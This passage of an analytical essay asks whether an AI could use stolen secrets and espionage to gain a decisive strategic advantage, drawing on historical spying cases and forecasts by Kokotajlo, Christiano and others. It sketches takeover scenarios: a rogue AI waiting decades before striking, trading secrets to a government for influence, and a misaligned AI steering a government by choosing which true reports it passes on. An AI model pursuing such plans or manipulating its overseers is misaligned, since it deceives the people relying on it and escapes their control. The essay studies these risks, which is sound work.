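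An AI could also wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that does not age could plan over periods humans can hardly imagine, and might prefer restraint. Waiting would reduce the risk of exposure from any single action. But while it waits, stolen plans go out of date, developers replace their models every few months, and other AI systems improve.

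The AI would eventually have to use what it knew, and using secret information often exposes the spy. When the KGB arrested the CIA's agents in 1985, the CIA learned that somebody had betrayed them. An AI could use some secrets less conspicuously, for example by trading shares, but it could hardly build an army unnoticed.

### From knowledge to physical power

An AI could copy stolen knowledge and also build on it with research of its own, something most past thieves did badly. In 2026 AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so they can make original discoveries. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power, partly because trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem used to be too expensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI capable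 of replacing human researchers will greatly speed up technological progress.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. A proof needs no raw materials and a computer can check it, whereas a jet engine has to run for many hours before anyone knows whether its blades will last. The proofs also gave nobody a lasting secret lead, because they were published.

Production is harder to speed up. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that making computer chips can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and that a shortage of one input can stop production. An AI that had stolen every chip design would still need factories. As with Soviet plutonium, faster design work would not deliver the finished product sooner if the completion date depended on production.

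Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, suggested in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI manipulating events or advising one side. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men partly because local rebels joined them. An AI with stolen secrets could similarly offer them to a government in return for influence, and use that government's factories and soldiers. This is the most plausible way for an AI to turn information into physical power, but it would then depend on people who might distrust it or change sides.

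Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more sceptical in the same discussion. He argued that war needs heavy investment in people and equipment, and that a dominant company was more likely to have its property seized by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do well against an unprepared world, but expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. That preparation is incomplete. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

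The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence must bring greater power. Bostrom compared a superintelligent machine's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not control what mice do. The historical cases support Davis to some extent, since well-informed states often lacked the means to act. But humans eventually gained power over both animals by accumulating knowledge, as an AI that secretly gathered information would also be doing.

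### Keeping the lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo made the most detailed case for a lasting lead. Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would shrink from 30 years to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project in such a world would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

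An AI project could get ahead of its rivals by using their published work and keeping its own discoveries secret, even if it made fewer discoveries than they did combined. Suppose ten projects can all use 100 new published discoveries a year, and each makes 10 more a year that it hides. After three years, each project would have 330 discoveries, but one that secretly read the other nine's files would have 600. This large lead depends on no two projects having made the same discovery. If all ten had made the same 30 secret discoveries, the spying project would have gained nothing.

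Kokotajlo's argument also depends on leaks and spying staying close to their present rate, so that rivals cannot steal the leader's discoveries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI could collect secrets almost everywhere, because rivals with similar AI systems could then steal the leader's discoveries and catch up. An AI could keep its lead only if it was much better than every rival at both stealing secrets and protecting them.

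*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on hacking in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed, but warned that these models might not match the latest jumps in ability. A lag of several months is small by historical standards, but by Kokotajlo's reasoning it could be decisive if progress became a hundred times faster.

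A research lead becomes a military advantage only if weapons can be built as quickly as discoveries are made. If turning a discovery into a weapon takes two years, and rivals make the same discovery four months after the leader, the leader has the weapon to itself for only four months. Rivals may also notice the factories being built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that a decisive advantage would require a lead big enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

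*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, if AI systems improved very rapidly. Secret information would be especially valuable against such deterrents, because a state could no longer count on retaliating if its enemy knew where all its missile submarines were. But the enemy would still need enough weapons to sink them all at about the same time.

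Defenders are improving too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI is helping people find and fix software flaws "faster than ever". Each repair removes a possible way in, though it cannot recover what an intruder has already copied.

Stolen information alone is unlikely to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage. AI systems may soon be able to collect and understand far more secrets than any intelligence service, but an AI would also need to control large industries or armed forces and have a lead that rivals could not steal or match. A sudden, very large jump in one system's research ability could create that lead, but most of the advantage would then come from the research.

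### A state that uses AI to spy

States already use AI for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. People directed the campaign, and Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

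A state has the factories and soldiers that an AI acting alone would lack, and it doesn't have to hide from its own officials. But its leaders still have to believe what the AI reports and live with the results. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents. It held back partly to avoid casualties. An AI that did not care about casualties would not be limited in this way, so Mateusz argues an AI might be able to overthrow or badly damage civilisation even if no state could use AI to dominate it.

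The most worrying case combines the two. A government might give a misaligned AI access to its own secrets and everything its spies collected, and come to rely on the AI's reports. The AI would not have to break in, and it would already have the trust that Sorge never won in Moscow. It could influence the government by choosing which true reports to pass on. Filipp Golikov, Stalin's military intelligence chief, did something similar in 1941 when he dismissed accurate warnings as disinformation, but other officials could still send Stalin reports that contradicted him. A government that used the same AI to collect, analyse and check its intelligence would lose that protection.
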